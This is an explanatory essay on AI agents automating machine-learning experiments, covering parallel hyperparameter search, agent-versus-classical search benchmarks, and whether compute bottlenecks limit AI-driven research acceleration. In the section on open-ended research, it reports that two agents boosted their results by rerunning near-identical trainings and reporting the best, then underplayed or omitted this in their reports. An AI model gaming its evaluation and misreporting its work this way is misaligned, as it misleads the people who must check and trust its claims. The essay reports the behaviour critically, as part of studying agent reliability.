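In the original loop, each experiment builds on the result of the one before, so extra chips would sit idle. SkyPilot is an open-source tool for running jobs on rented machines. Its developers used it to give 16 chips to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. In about eight hours, the agent submitted roughly 910 experiments, of which about 700 gave valid results.

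The sixteen chips completed about 90 experiments an hour. One chip completes ten, because each experiment takes five minutes of training and about one minute of preparation. The speed-up is therefore 9, and the parallel efficiency is 56 percent, since sixteen fully occupied chips would have completed 160 an hour. Some of the shortfall probably came from runs that crashed.

The agent also searched differently, running 10 to 13 experiments at a time, often as a small grid, such as three values of weight decay combined with four learning rates. Grids this small avoid most of the waste that Bergstra and Bengio found in large ones, and they can show that two settings work well only together. In one round the agent tried six model widths and saw at once that wider models did better. SkyPilot suggests that an agent with one chip might have tried a slightly wider model, seen no gain and moved on.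 A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, replied that such an agent could also run all 12 experiments of a grid before deciding anything. The extra chips made it quick to run a full grid, and perhaps made the agent more likely to do so.

The gains shrank as the search went on:

| Experiments | What the agent mainly changed | Loss in bits per byte | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | Batch size, weight decay and other common settings | 1.003 to 0.981 | 0.022 |
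| 200–420 | Model width | 0.981 to 0.977 | 0.004 |
| 420–560 | Settings for the wider model | 0.977 to 0.975 | 0.002 |
| 560–700 | Optimizer settings | 0.975 to 0.974 | 0.001 |
| 700–910 | Combinations of the above | 0.974 | under 0.0001 |

The first 200 experiments produced three quarters of the total gain. SkyPilot says the wider model contributed more than all the optimizer tuning combined, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

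Some of the later gains may have come from faster chips rather than better configurations. Thirteen of the chips were Nvidia H100s and three were H200s, which ran about 8 percent more training steps in five minutes. The same configuration reached a loss about 0.005 lower on an H200, which is more than the gain in any phase after the first. The loss of 0.975 came from an H200. If the 0.977 before it came from an H100, the faster chip alone could explain the drop.

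The agent worked out the difference between the chips from its own results. It began trying ideas on the H100s and repeating the best two or three on the H200s, a simple form of promotion. Some rankings reversed in the repeat runs. For example, lowering the learning rate to 3 percent of its peak by the end of training sometimes beat 5 percent on the H100s, but consistently lost on the H200s. SkyPilot attributes this to longer runs benefiting from a higher rate near the end.

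If 8 percent more training can reverse a ranking, training for days could reverse many more. Several of the agent's findings depend on the five-minute limit. Halving the batch size helped because it allowed more steps, and models with ten or more layers crashed or did worse because they got too few. Another Hacker News commenter worried that the agent might choose changes that speed up learning in the first five minutes but raise the final loss of a long run. This is the short-horizon bias Wu and colleagues described. Karpathy's 24-layer test suggests that many changes still help in a longer run, but it used changes from a different search.

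SkyPilot also reports that the 16-chip search reached its best loss nine times as fast as a simulated one-chip search, in eight hours instead of 72. The simulation appears to assume that an agent with one chip would need about as many experiments as the agent with 16, since 700 experiments at ten an hour take 70 hours. The one-chip agent might need fewer, because it could use every result before choosing the next experiment, or more, if it got stuck on a poor design. The ninefold figure is therefore good evidence that parallel agents run experiments faster, but weak evidence of how much sooner they find good settings.

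By the same figures, the parallel search used 128 chip-hours to do what the simulated search did in 72. The total cost was under $300, including about $9 for the language model. When agents cost this little to run, training still accounts for almost all the cost of such a search.

### Agents against ordinary search methods

Most of the changes that autoresearch kept were new values for existing settings, which ordinary search programs can also find. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) ran both approaches on the same task. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one H200, divided into five-minute trials, and three repetitions with different random seeds.

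The ordinary programs were random search, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, SMAC and CMA-ES. CMA-ES draws configurations from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the ones that did well. All four programs searched over 14 hyperparameters, which a script collected from Karpathy's training file, within ranges the researchers set by hand. Some of the language models had to choose values for the same 14 hyperparameters, while others could edit the code freely, as in autoresearch.

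All methods started from a loss of about 0.991. The table gives the average of the best results from the three repetitions:

| Method | Lowest loss | Standard deviation | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| CMA-ES with Qwen3.5, 27 billion weights | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| Parzen estimator | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, editing code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
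| SMAC | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, editing code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, editing code | 0.9826 | 0.0004 | 3% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

The three model-guided or evolutionary programs beat every agent except Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6's average is 0.0002 above the Parzen estimator's, about a tenth of the standard error of the difference, so three repetitions are too few to tell which is better.

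Memory limits explain much of the ranking. A configuration that is too large for the chip fails within half a minute and provides no information except that the search should avoid that region. More than half of the random draws failed this way, so narrower ranges would probably have helped random search a lot. Two methods that used Qwen3.5 to predict which settings would do well failed in 48 and 61 percent of trials, about as often as random search, although they had the full record of earlier failures. The agent at the bottom of the table almost never ran out of memory because it made only tiny changes to the starting configuration, but its results hardly improved.

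Editing code required a much more capable model than choosing settings did. A version of Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion weights made no progress by editing code, ending at 0.9910, while the 27-billion-weight version reached 0.9814. The two did equally badly at choosing values for the 14 settings.

The winning method, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposes a configuration for every trial. On 30 percent of trials, the language model is given the proposal, the position and shape of the distribution it was drawn from, the five best configurations and the last 20 trials. It can then choose a different configuration, and nearly always does. CMA-ES updates on the result as it would on any other. Centaur reached 0.9766 even with the 0.8-billion-parameter model. With Opus 4.6, its lead over the Parzen estimator was about twice the standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

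The trials ran one at a time, with the results of all earlier trials available to each method, so the experiment doesn't show how the methods would compare with 16 or 100 workers. The comparison also didn't count the language models' inference time, and it left out methods such as ASHA, which stop weak runs early. Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models than the ones in the table, and the improvement from Qwen3.5 to Opus 4.6 suggests that code editing would benefit the most from them.

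### The same ideas, tested more carefully

In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect tested 18 models, including some of those newer ones, on a longer task. It ran 153 experiments on a public contest to train a language model with 124 million weights to a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs, no internet access and a training script that needed 3,290 steps. The best human entry needed 2,600. Most improvements that count in this contest are changes to the optimizer and its schedule.

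| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human record | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

Returns diminished here too. Fable 5 closed 41 percent of the gap on its first day and took more than a week to close another 41 percent.

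Small differences in the table mean little, because two runs of the same model typically ended 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model, compared them after a day and continued only the most promising one, much as successive halving does. The table therefore shows each model's best run, and the runs differ in length. Still, Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect compared the models after equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal amounts of generated text.

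The agents mostly found the same ideas, all similar to published ones. The better agents achieved larger improvements with them because they were better at telling a real improvement from noise. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe with eight fixed seeds and reach an average loss below 3.27859. A recipe with a true loss of exactly 3.28 has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. If the noise is normal, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between single runs. If one recipe's true loss is 0.001 lower than another's, the worse recipe will look better about 29 percent of the time with one run of each. With eight runs of each, that falls to about 6 percent, but the comparison takes eight times the compute.

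Weaker models often rejected a whole family of ideas after one run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful change this way. Stronger models ran borderline ideas with three seeds, and used eight only when the result seemed worth the extra runs. They also revisited old results, because a change that did nothing in one recipe may help in another. Opus 5 retuned an optimizer setting after changing its recipe and got a new record. Kimi K3 removed two components that had produced its previous record, because a later change had made them useless.

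Many agents also studied the noise. Prime Intellect's instructions included a slightly high estimate of it, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the noise instead of relying on that figure. In 42 runs the agent found that repeating a recipe with the same seed gives slightly different losses, because the chips don't repeat their calculations exactly. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that compares two recipes on the same seed can detect smaller differences with the same amount of compute.

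These habits matter for any search that runs many trials. With more chips, an agent gets more results per hour, including more that look good only by chance. If it can't recognise those, it will base its next round of experiments on them.

### Research without a score to climb

In the speedrun, as in autoresearch, the agents knew exactly which number to lower and could measure it within minutes or hours. Agents have done much worse when they had to invent a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 chip-hours each to invent a technique for the later training of language models. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen that method.

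Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain by a generous measure, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and excluded improvements that didn't come from the technique, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned.

Both agents also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical runs and reporting the best. This works on any noisy measure. The best of 20 identical runs is on average 1.9 standard deviations better than the typical one. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol left them out of its report. Prime Intellect's rule of eight fixed seeds would have prevented this, and its designers had added such limits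 because agents in earlier tests had abused repeated runs. An open-ended project has no such rule unless someone writes one, so a person has to check the agent's claims.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method during training, but neither matched it. Astra came closest, with a partial copy of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but stopped after several experiments gave negative results.

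In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers to write down each paper's main research question, then gave agents the question, six days and thousands of dollars for computing. The same researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The preprint, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, reports that the agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions.

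Some of the agents' proposed directions impressed the reviewers, but the agents dropped these directions after quick tests on poor or artificial data. A search makes the same mistake when it stops a slow-starting run too early, except that here the agents also designed the misleading tests. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never changed course. They finished with hours left and less than half of their language-model budget spent, so more computing would hardly have helped.

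Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them are known for a particular position on self-improving AI. They disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got locked into early decisions. Still, the result fits Epoch AI's. In both cases, the agents could run experiments but handled discouraging or ambiguous results badly.

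### What agents add to hyperparameter search

Critics of autoresearch told Karpathy that he had rediscovered automated machine learning, which companies such as Google have used for years to choose model designs and settings. In replies that Kahn quotes, Karpathy objected that his agent can write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet, and he called older automated design search useless by comparison. But on Hacker News he conceded that without more specific instructions the agent currently defaults to "something resembling hyperparameter tuning".

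A second round of experiments partly supports Karpathy's side of the argument. He told the agent to take ideas from another project that trains small models quickly. The agent did a lot of tuning, but it also wrote new architecture code, including an extra connection between layers, and some of it helped. The training time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. An ordinary search program could not have written that code, though the ideas came from people.

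The largest analysis of what agents choose to try is *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Xiaoyi Li, 2026), which covers 10,469 experiments. Two agents, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, spent 27 days designing models to detect collisions in dashboard-camera videos. Li is connected with Orze, the open-source system that ran the experiments. In each cycle, an agent proposed three to five designs, and a program expanded the promising ones into variants with different settings, producing about 25 candidates. The experiments ran on 16 chips, which were busy only about 31 percent of the time.

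Li found that the choice of architecture explained 94 percent of the variation in scores, and the other hyperparameters 6 percent. On a second set of videos, architecture explained 75 percent. Li takes this as evidence that the agents did real design work instead of tuning. But these percentages depend on which options are compared. The most important choice was which of six ready-made networks to use for turning the video frames into numbers. One of them, V-JEPA 2, was far better than the rest, and all of the 100 best experiments used it. Any search that mixed good and bad networks would have found that this choice explained most of the variation. The 94 percent shows that the choice mattered, but not whether an agent was needed to make it.

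A comparison with random search bears on that question more directly. Li measured average precision, a score with a maximum of 1, and trained 172 random configurations from the same menu of options:

| Search | Best score after 50 experiments | After 100 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| Random search | 0.965 | 0.975 | not run |

The agents were clearly ahead, but they had a head start. Their count begins after the last of four bug fixes in the software, by which time they had already run more than 7,000 experiments. The bugs distorted some of the results, but the agents would still have learned a good deal from them. The random search started with no earlier results, but it didn't need many trials to find the most important choice, since about eight of its first 50 draws would be expected to use V-JEPA 2.

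After the bug fixes, the agents improved very slowly. Li fitted their best score after N experiments with the formula

a − bN^(−c),

where a is the score the search approaches and b sets the size of the initial gap. The fitted value of c was 0.11, so halving the remaining gap takes 2^(1/0.11), or about 550 times as many experiments. Over the whole 27 days, c appeared to be 0.34, but most of that faster progress came from the bug fixes. Repairing the software had done more for the best score than most of the agents' new configurations.

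The ability to fix code that crashes is one of the clearer advantages of an agent. When a trial crashed, Orze used a language model to read the error message and correct the code. Of 64 attempts, 52 worked the first time. Random search or ASHA would have recorded a failed trial and moved on, even if the configuration was good and only the code was wrong.

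## How far AI-run research can work in parallel

An AI company can run thousands of copies of one agent, and each copy can start experiments at any hour. Some people therefore expect research to speed up enormously once agents do most of it. The argument has four premises:

1. Many experiments don't need each other's results, so they can run at the same time.
2. Cheap runs rank ideas correctly, so most experiments can be short or small.
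3. There is enough compute for all of them.
4. The steps that still have to follow one another are short.

All four conditions have to hold. For example, a company with perfect small-scale tests but no spare chips would only build up a queue of good ideas.

### Eight rounds of 100 trials

Suppose a project needs eight rounds of experiments. Each round has 100 trials, and each trial takes one worker one day. The researchers can't choose the next 100 trials until they know which one did best in the current round. The project takes 800 worker-days.

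| Workers | Wall-clock time | Speed-up | Parallel efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 days | 1 | 100% |
| 100 | 8 days | 100 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 8 days | 100 | 1% |

Adding 9,900 workers to the first 100 doesn't shorten the project, because its eight rounds must run one after another. The team could use the extra workers to test 10,000 options per round instead of 100, which would find better options but still take eight days.

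A project with 10,000 workers could also start round two before round one ends. While 100 workers run the first round, the other 9,900 can run the second round's trials for 99 of the 100 possible winners. Two rounds then usually fit into one day and the project takes about four days, but it uses up to 40,000 worker-days instead of 800. Fitting three rounds into a day would take about a million workers. Someone must also plan the second round for every possible winner in advance, which is easy if the next step is to try nearby learning rates but impossible if it depends on understanding why a run failed.

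Splitting each trial across 100 workers would help far more, if the trials can be divided that well. Even if half the capacity went to waste, a trial would take 29 minutes and the project less than four hours.

### How much research has to wait

Some research can be done in any order. Models could train on all 25 DataDecide corpora at once, and so could the hundreds of random configurations that Lourie and colleagues used to fit a scaling law. Teams working on data, optimizers and later stages of training can also work in parallel.

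But improvements interact. In Opus 5's and Kimi K3's runs in Prime Intellect's contest, later changes altered the value of earlier ones. Large companies face the same difficulty when they combine the work of many teams. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on how its researchers use agents, describes the last step as integrating winning ideas into a core training run, and notes that a failure at any stage can hold up the whole process.

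Researchers can find many interactions between changes without waiting for the results of earlier runs. Six changes, each either on or off, give 64 combinations, which can all train at once. Each change is present in 32 runs and absent from the other 32, so every run helps to measure all six. The results also show which pairs work only together. Twenty changes give about a million combinations, but a random sample of a few hundred would still reveal the larger effects. However, somebody has to propose all the changes beforehand.

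Copies of one agent may not propose very different changes. Prime Intellect found that even different models mostly arrived at the same ideas. The expenditure horizon is a way to measure how soon an agent runs out of new ideas. It is the budget with which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than people only below that budget.

A preliminary estimate comes from six long agent runs on a version of the same contest that counts training time instead of steps. The agents started from a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. After more than $10,000 of spending, the horizons were between zero and $3,000. For people, a further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500, so $3,000 would buy them little more than 1 percent. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but a repeat test confirmed none of it. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

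Even if $1,000 spent on an agent beats $1,000 spent on people, a second copy of the agent won't double the gain if the agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, because the second copy will find what the first already found. The dollar figures are rough, since the human cost comes mainly from interviews with two frequent contributors. Newer models probably have longer horizons. In Prime Intellect's test, Fable 5 closed about twice as much of the gap to the human record as Opus 4.8 did.

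### What shorter runs gain and risk

If the eight-round project used runs a tenth as long, it would take 0.8 days on 100 workers instead of eight. The risk is that a short run picks the wrong winner. If it picks the right one 80 percent of the time, as small models did for pairs of corpora in DataDecide, all eight choices are right only about 17 percent of the time. (Finding the best of 100 is harder than ordering a pair, so even this is generous.)

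Training the best ten of each round to the end would fix most of these mistakes, but each round would again take a day. With more workers, the team can avoid much of that delay by starting each round as soon as the short results are in, while the earlier round keeps training. If the full results contradict the early choice, the team throws away the later rounds and restarts from the true winner.

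A correct early choice costs 0.1 days and a wrong one costs a full day, so each of the first seven choices takes 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28 days on average. The last round has to run to the end, which brings the total to

7 × 0.28 + 1 ≈ 3 days.

This needs up to 800 workers at a time and wastes some of their work, but the final choices are as reliable as those of the eight-day project. If the short runs were right only half the time, the project would take nearly five days.

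The calculation assumes that a one-day run gives the right answer. For a language model, even the "full" run in such a project usually trains a small model as a proxy for a much larger one, and background checks at the same size can't reveal a design that helps only at scale. A good result in pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text, also doesn't settle what happens in later stages. In Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he points out that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Research on reinforcement learning needs its own tests that take little compute.

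### Giving each run more chips

The other way to shorten a round is to speed up every run without cutting its training. In the simplest arrangement, each chip processes part of the batch, and the chips then exchange their results so that they all make the same change to the weights. Adding chips reduces the calculation each one does but hardly changes how much data each has to exchange, because that depends on the size of the model.

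Suppose a training step takes one chip eight seconds, and the exchange takes 0.1 seconds however many chips take part:

| Chips | Time per step | Speed-up | Parallel efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 s | 1 | 100% |
| 16 | 0.60 s | 13 | 83% |
| 128 | 0.16 s | 49 | 38% |
| 1,024 | 0.11 s | 74 | 7% |

Adding chips can't make the step shorter than 0.1 seconds. Real systems do part of the exchange during the calculation, which moves the limit but doesn't remove it.

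One image network in the ASHA paper takes 24 days to train on one chip and about two days on 16. With 128 chips, a team could train 128 configurations at once and see the results after 24 days. It could instead train eight at a time on 16 chips each and get about 96 results in the same 24 days. The second plan produces about a quarter fewer results, but they arrive in 12 rounds, and the team can use what it learns from each round to choose the next eight configurations.

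A larger batch gives each chip more work between exchanges, so training can use more chips efficiently. It also makes each step more accurate, but only up to a point. Once the batch average is accurate, more examples barely change the direction of the step. That direction is only right near the current weights, so training still has to take the step before computing the next direction.

The critical batch size, B_crit, marks where this happens. The formula from Bergsma and colleagues for the data a run needs, D₀(1 + B/B_crit), gives the number of steps when divided by the batch size B:

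steps = D₀/B + D₀/B_crit.

A larger batch shrinks only the first term. The second is a minimum that no batch size can beat.

| Batch size ÷ B_crit | Steps ÷ minimum steps | Data ÷ minimum data |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 17 |

Going from 4 to 16 times the critical batch size saves 15 percent of the steps and takes more than three times the computation.

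In Bergsma and colleagues' 2025 measurements, B_crit grew roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so the minimum number of steps, D₀/B_crit, grows that way too. Training on 100 times the data therefore raises the minimum about tenfold, even with unlimited chips. If each step takes one second and the smaller run needs at least 10,000 steps, the minimum training time rises from 2.8 hours to about 28 hours.

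The same rule also limits how much extra chips can speed up a small experiment. A run on a hundredth of the data has a critical batch size only a tenth as large, so it can make good use of far fewer chips. A company with a huge cluster therefore can't make a small test finish instantly, but it can run many small tests at once. How much that helps depends on how many of them it can choose in advance.

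### Whether compute is the bottleneck

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that experiments account for most of the compute spending at AI companies. If final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, as Denain and Wu estimated, cancelling all of them would have given its other research and development only about 11 percent more compute. A company that wants to run ten times as many experiments of the same size has to obtain more chips or divert chips from serving customers.

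According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. But the number of agents can grow faster than the number of chips for their experiments, and what happens then is disputed.

Economists describe such cases with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let K be the compute for experiments and L the amount of research labour, human or AI, both set to 1 today. If the two matter equally at the start, the pace of progress is

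(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

With K fixed, the result depends heavily on σ:

| σ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got opposite results depending on how they defined K. When K was the total compute for research, σ was above 1, meaning labour could replace compute fairly easily. Labour could hardly replace K when it was the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of the leading models.

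The two versions differ because the leading models have grown. If a company's research compute and its largest training run both increase tenfold, it can run ten times as many experiments of a fixed size, but only the same number of experiments that each use 1 percent of the largest run's compute. So compute has become plentiful in the first version but not in the second. Data from four companies can't show which version is right, because that depends on what researchers can learn from small experiments.

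Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that capable AI researchers could compensate for fixed compute by running smaller experiments and choosing them better. Karpathy's agent, for example, kept about 20 of 700 changes, so an agent that could recognise the useful ones in advance would have needed about 20 runs instead of 700. Rejecting even half of the useless ones would have nearly doubled the useful results per chip. Nobody has shown that agents can reliably predict which changes will be useful, and the agents in Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues' test dropped promising directions after poor quick experiments.

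Epoch AI is more sceptical about small experiments. It argues that testing whether an algorithm scales well takes a lot of compute, and that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. It gives DeepSeek as a counterexample, since its researchers produced well-known efficiency improvements with far less compute. Companies with more chips can also pay for more experienced researchers, which makes it hard to tell how much compute contributed to their results. Epoch AI estimates that junior salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are around twice those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

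Late tests before a large run take a lot of compute. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reports in *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still considers compute the core bottleneck. He says the validation work before one large training run now uses as much compute as training an entire model did 18 months earlier. Altman has a reason to persuade investors that his company needs more chips, but his comparison fits the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, in which the important experiments grow with the models.

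A middle position sets σ to 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Doubling labour without adding compute raises the pace of research by 46 percent, and doubling the pace this way takes about 3.5 times the labour. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that AI caused 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli objects that faster researchers give a company a reason to buy more compute. Counting that compute separately reduces AI's share to less than half. He says this result doesn't depend on the exact formula.

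A limit on research compute slows progress only if labour can't easily replace that compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their compute and move most of it away from research on making models more capable. They estimate that capping this research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by roughly a year. Their example company starts with 64 percent of its compute in this research. Under Tadepalli's formula, cutting that share to 15 percent would slow progress to about 52 percent of its original pace. If compute and labour could not replace each other at all, the pace would fall to 23 percent.

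### Evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's September report gives some direct evidence that a shortage of chips delays experiments. In August 2026, security restrictions cut the computing that researchers could use with OpenAI's newest class of models, Astra, by 59.2 percent within a week. Use by other classes rose enough to offset about 85 percent of the drop, so researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run. The figures don't show whether those experiments were as valuable as the ones they replaced.

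The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record that month. OpenAI links the rise to its coding agents, but its compute had also grown a great deal, so we can't tell from the record how much each contributed. The report calls compute "another gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), extended these measurements. In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous member of the forum LessWrong noticed that the charts showed the use of coding agents rising by about 900 percent since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This would happen if agents had removed the shortage of labour but not the shortage of chips. It would also happen if each experiment had become larger, or if researchers used the agents mainly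 to write other code and analyse results. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how much compute each experiment used.

Anthropic's figures also suggest that compute matters for experiments. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that better algorithms have contributed most to recent progress. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If final training runs are smaller than outsiders thought and compute is still that important, much of its value must come from experiments that find better algorithms.

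Realistic tests also take less compute when the final run is smaller, but they still take a lot. An H100 chip working at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. At that speed, a test at 1 percent of a 10^26-operation run would occupy 10,000 chips for about three days, and eight rounds of 100 such tests would take more than six years. With tests at 0.01 percent of the large run, the same eight rounds would take 23 days. Whether 10,000 chips are enough therefore depends on whether tests a hundred times smaller give the same answers.

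### The time between experiments

As experiments get faster, other work takes up a larger share of a project's time. Suppose people need four hours after each of the eight rounds to study the results and plan the next. With one-day trials, the project takes 9.3 days. With trials a tenth as long, it takes 2.1 days, so making the experiments ten times as fast speeds up the project only 4.4 times. If agents did the analysis and planning in 15 minutes per round, the project with the shorter trials would take 21 hours.

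Agents can already do some of this work alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 35 percent of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13 percent in March. At that rate, three such tasks in a row would all succeed unaided only about 4 percent of the time. According to the September report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of this length over the previous six months. Agents also did very little of the high-level planning, so an agent that finishes at midnight and needs a decision may have to wait until morning for a person to make it.

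Faster experiments don't shorten the final training run, for which Epoch AI uses three months as an example. If a company needs eight days of experiments before a 90-day run, shortening the experiments to 0.8 days cuts the total time by only 7 percent. The company can continue its research during those 90 days, so the long run delays each model but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of improvements found per year. The delay matters more for self-improvement, because agents can use a better training method in their next small experiment but can't benefit from a stronger model until its training is finished.
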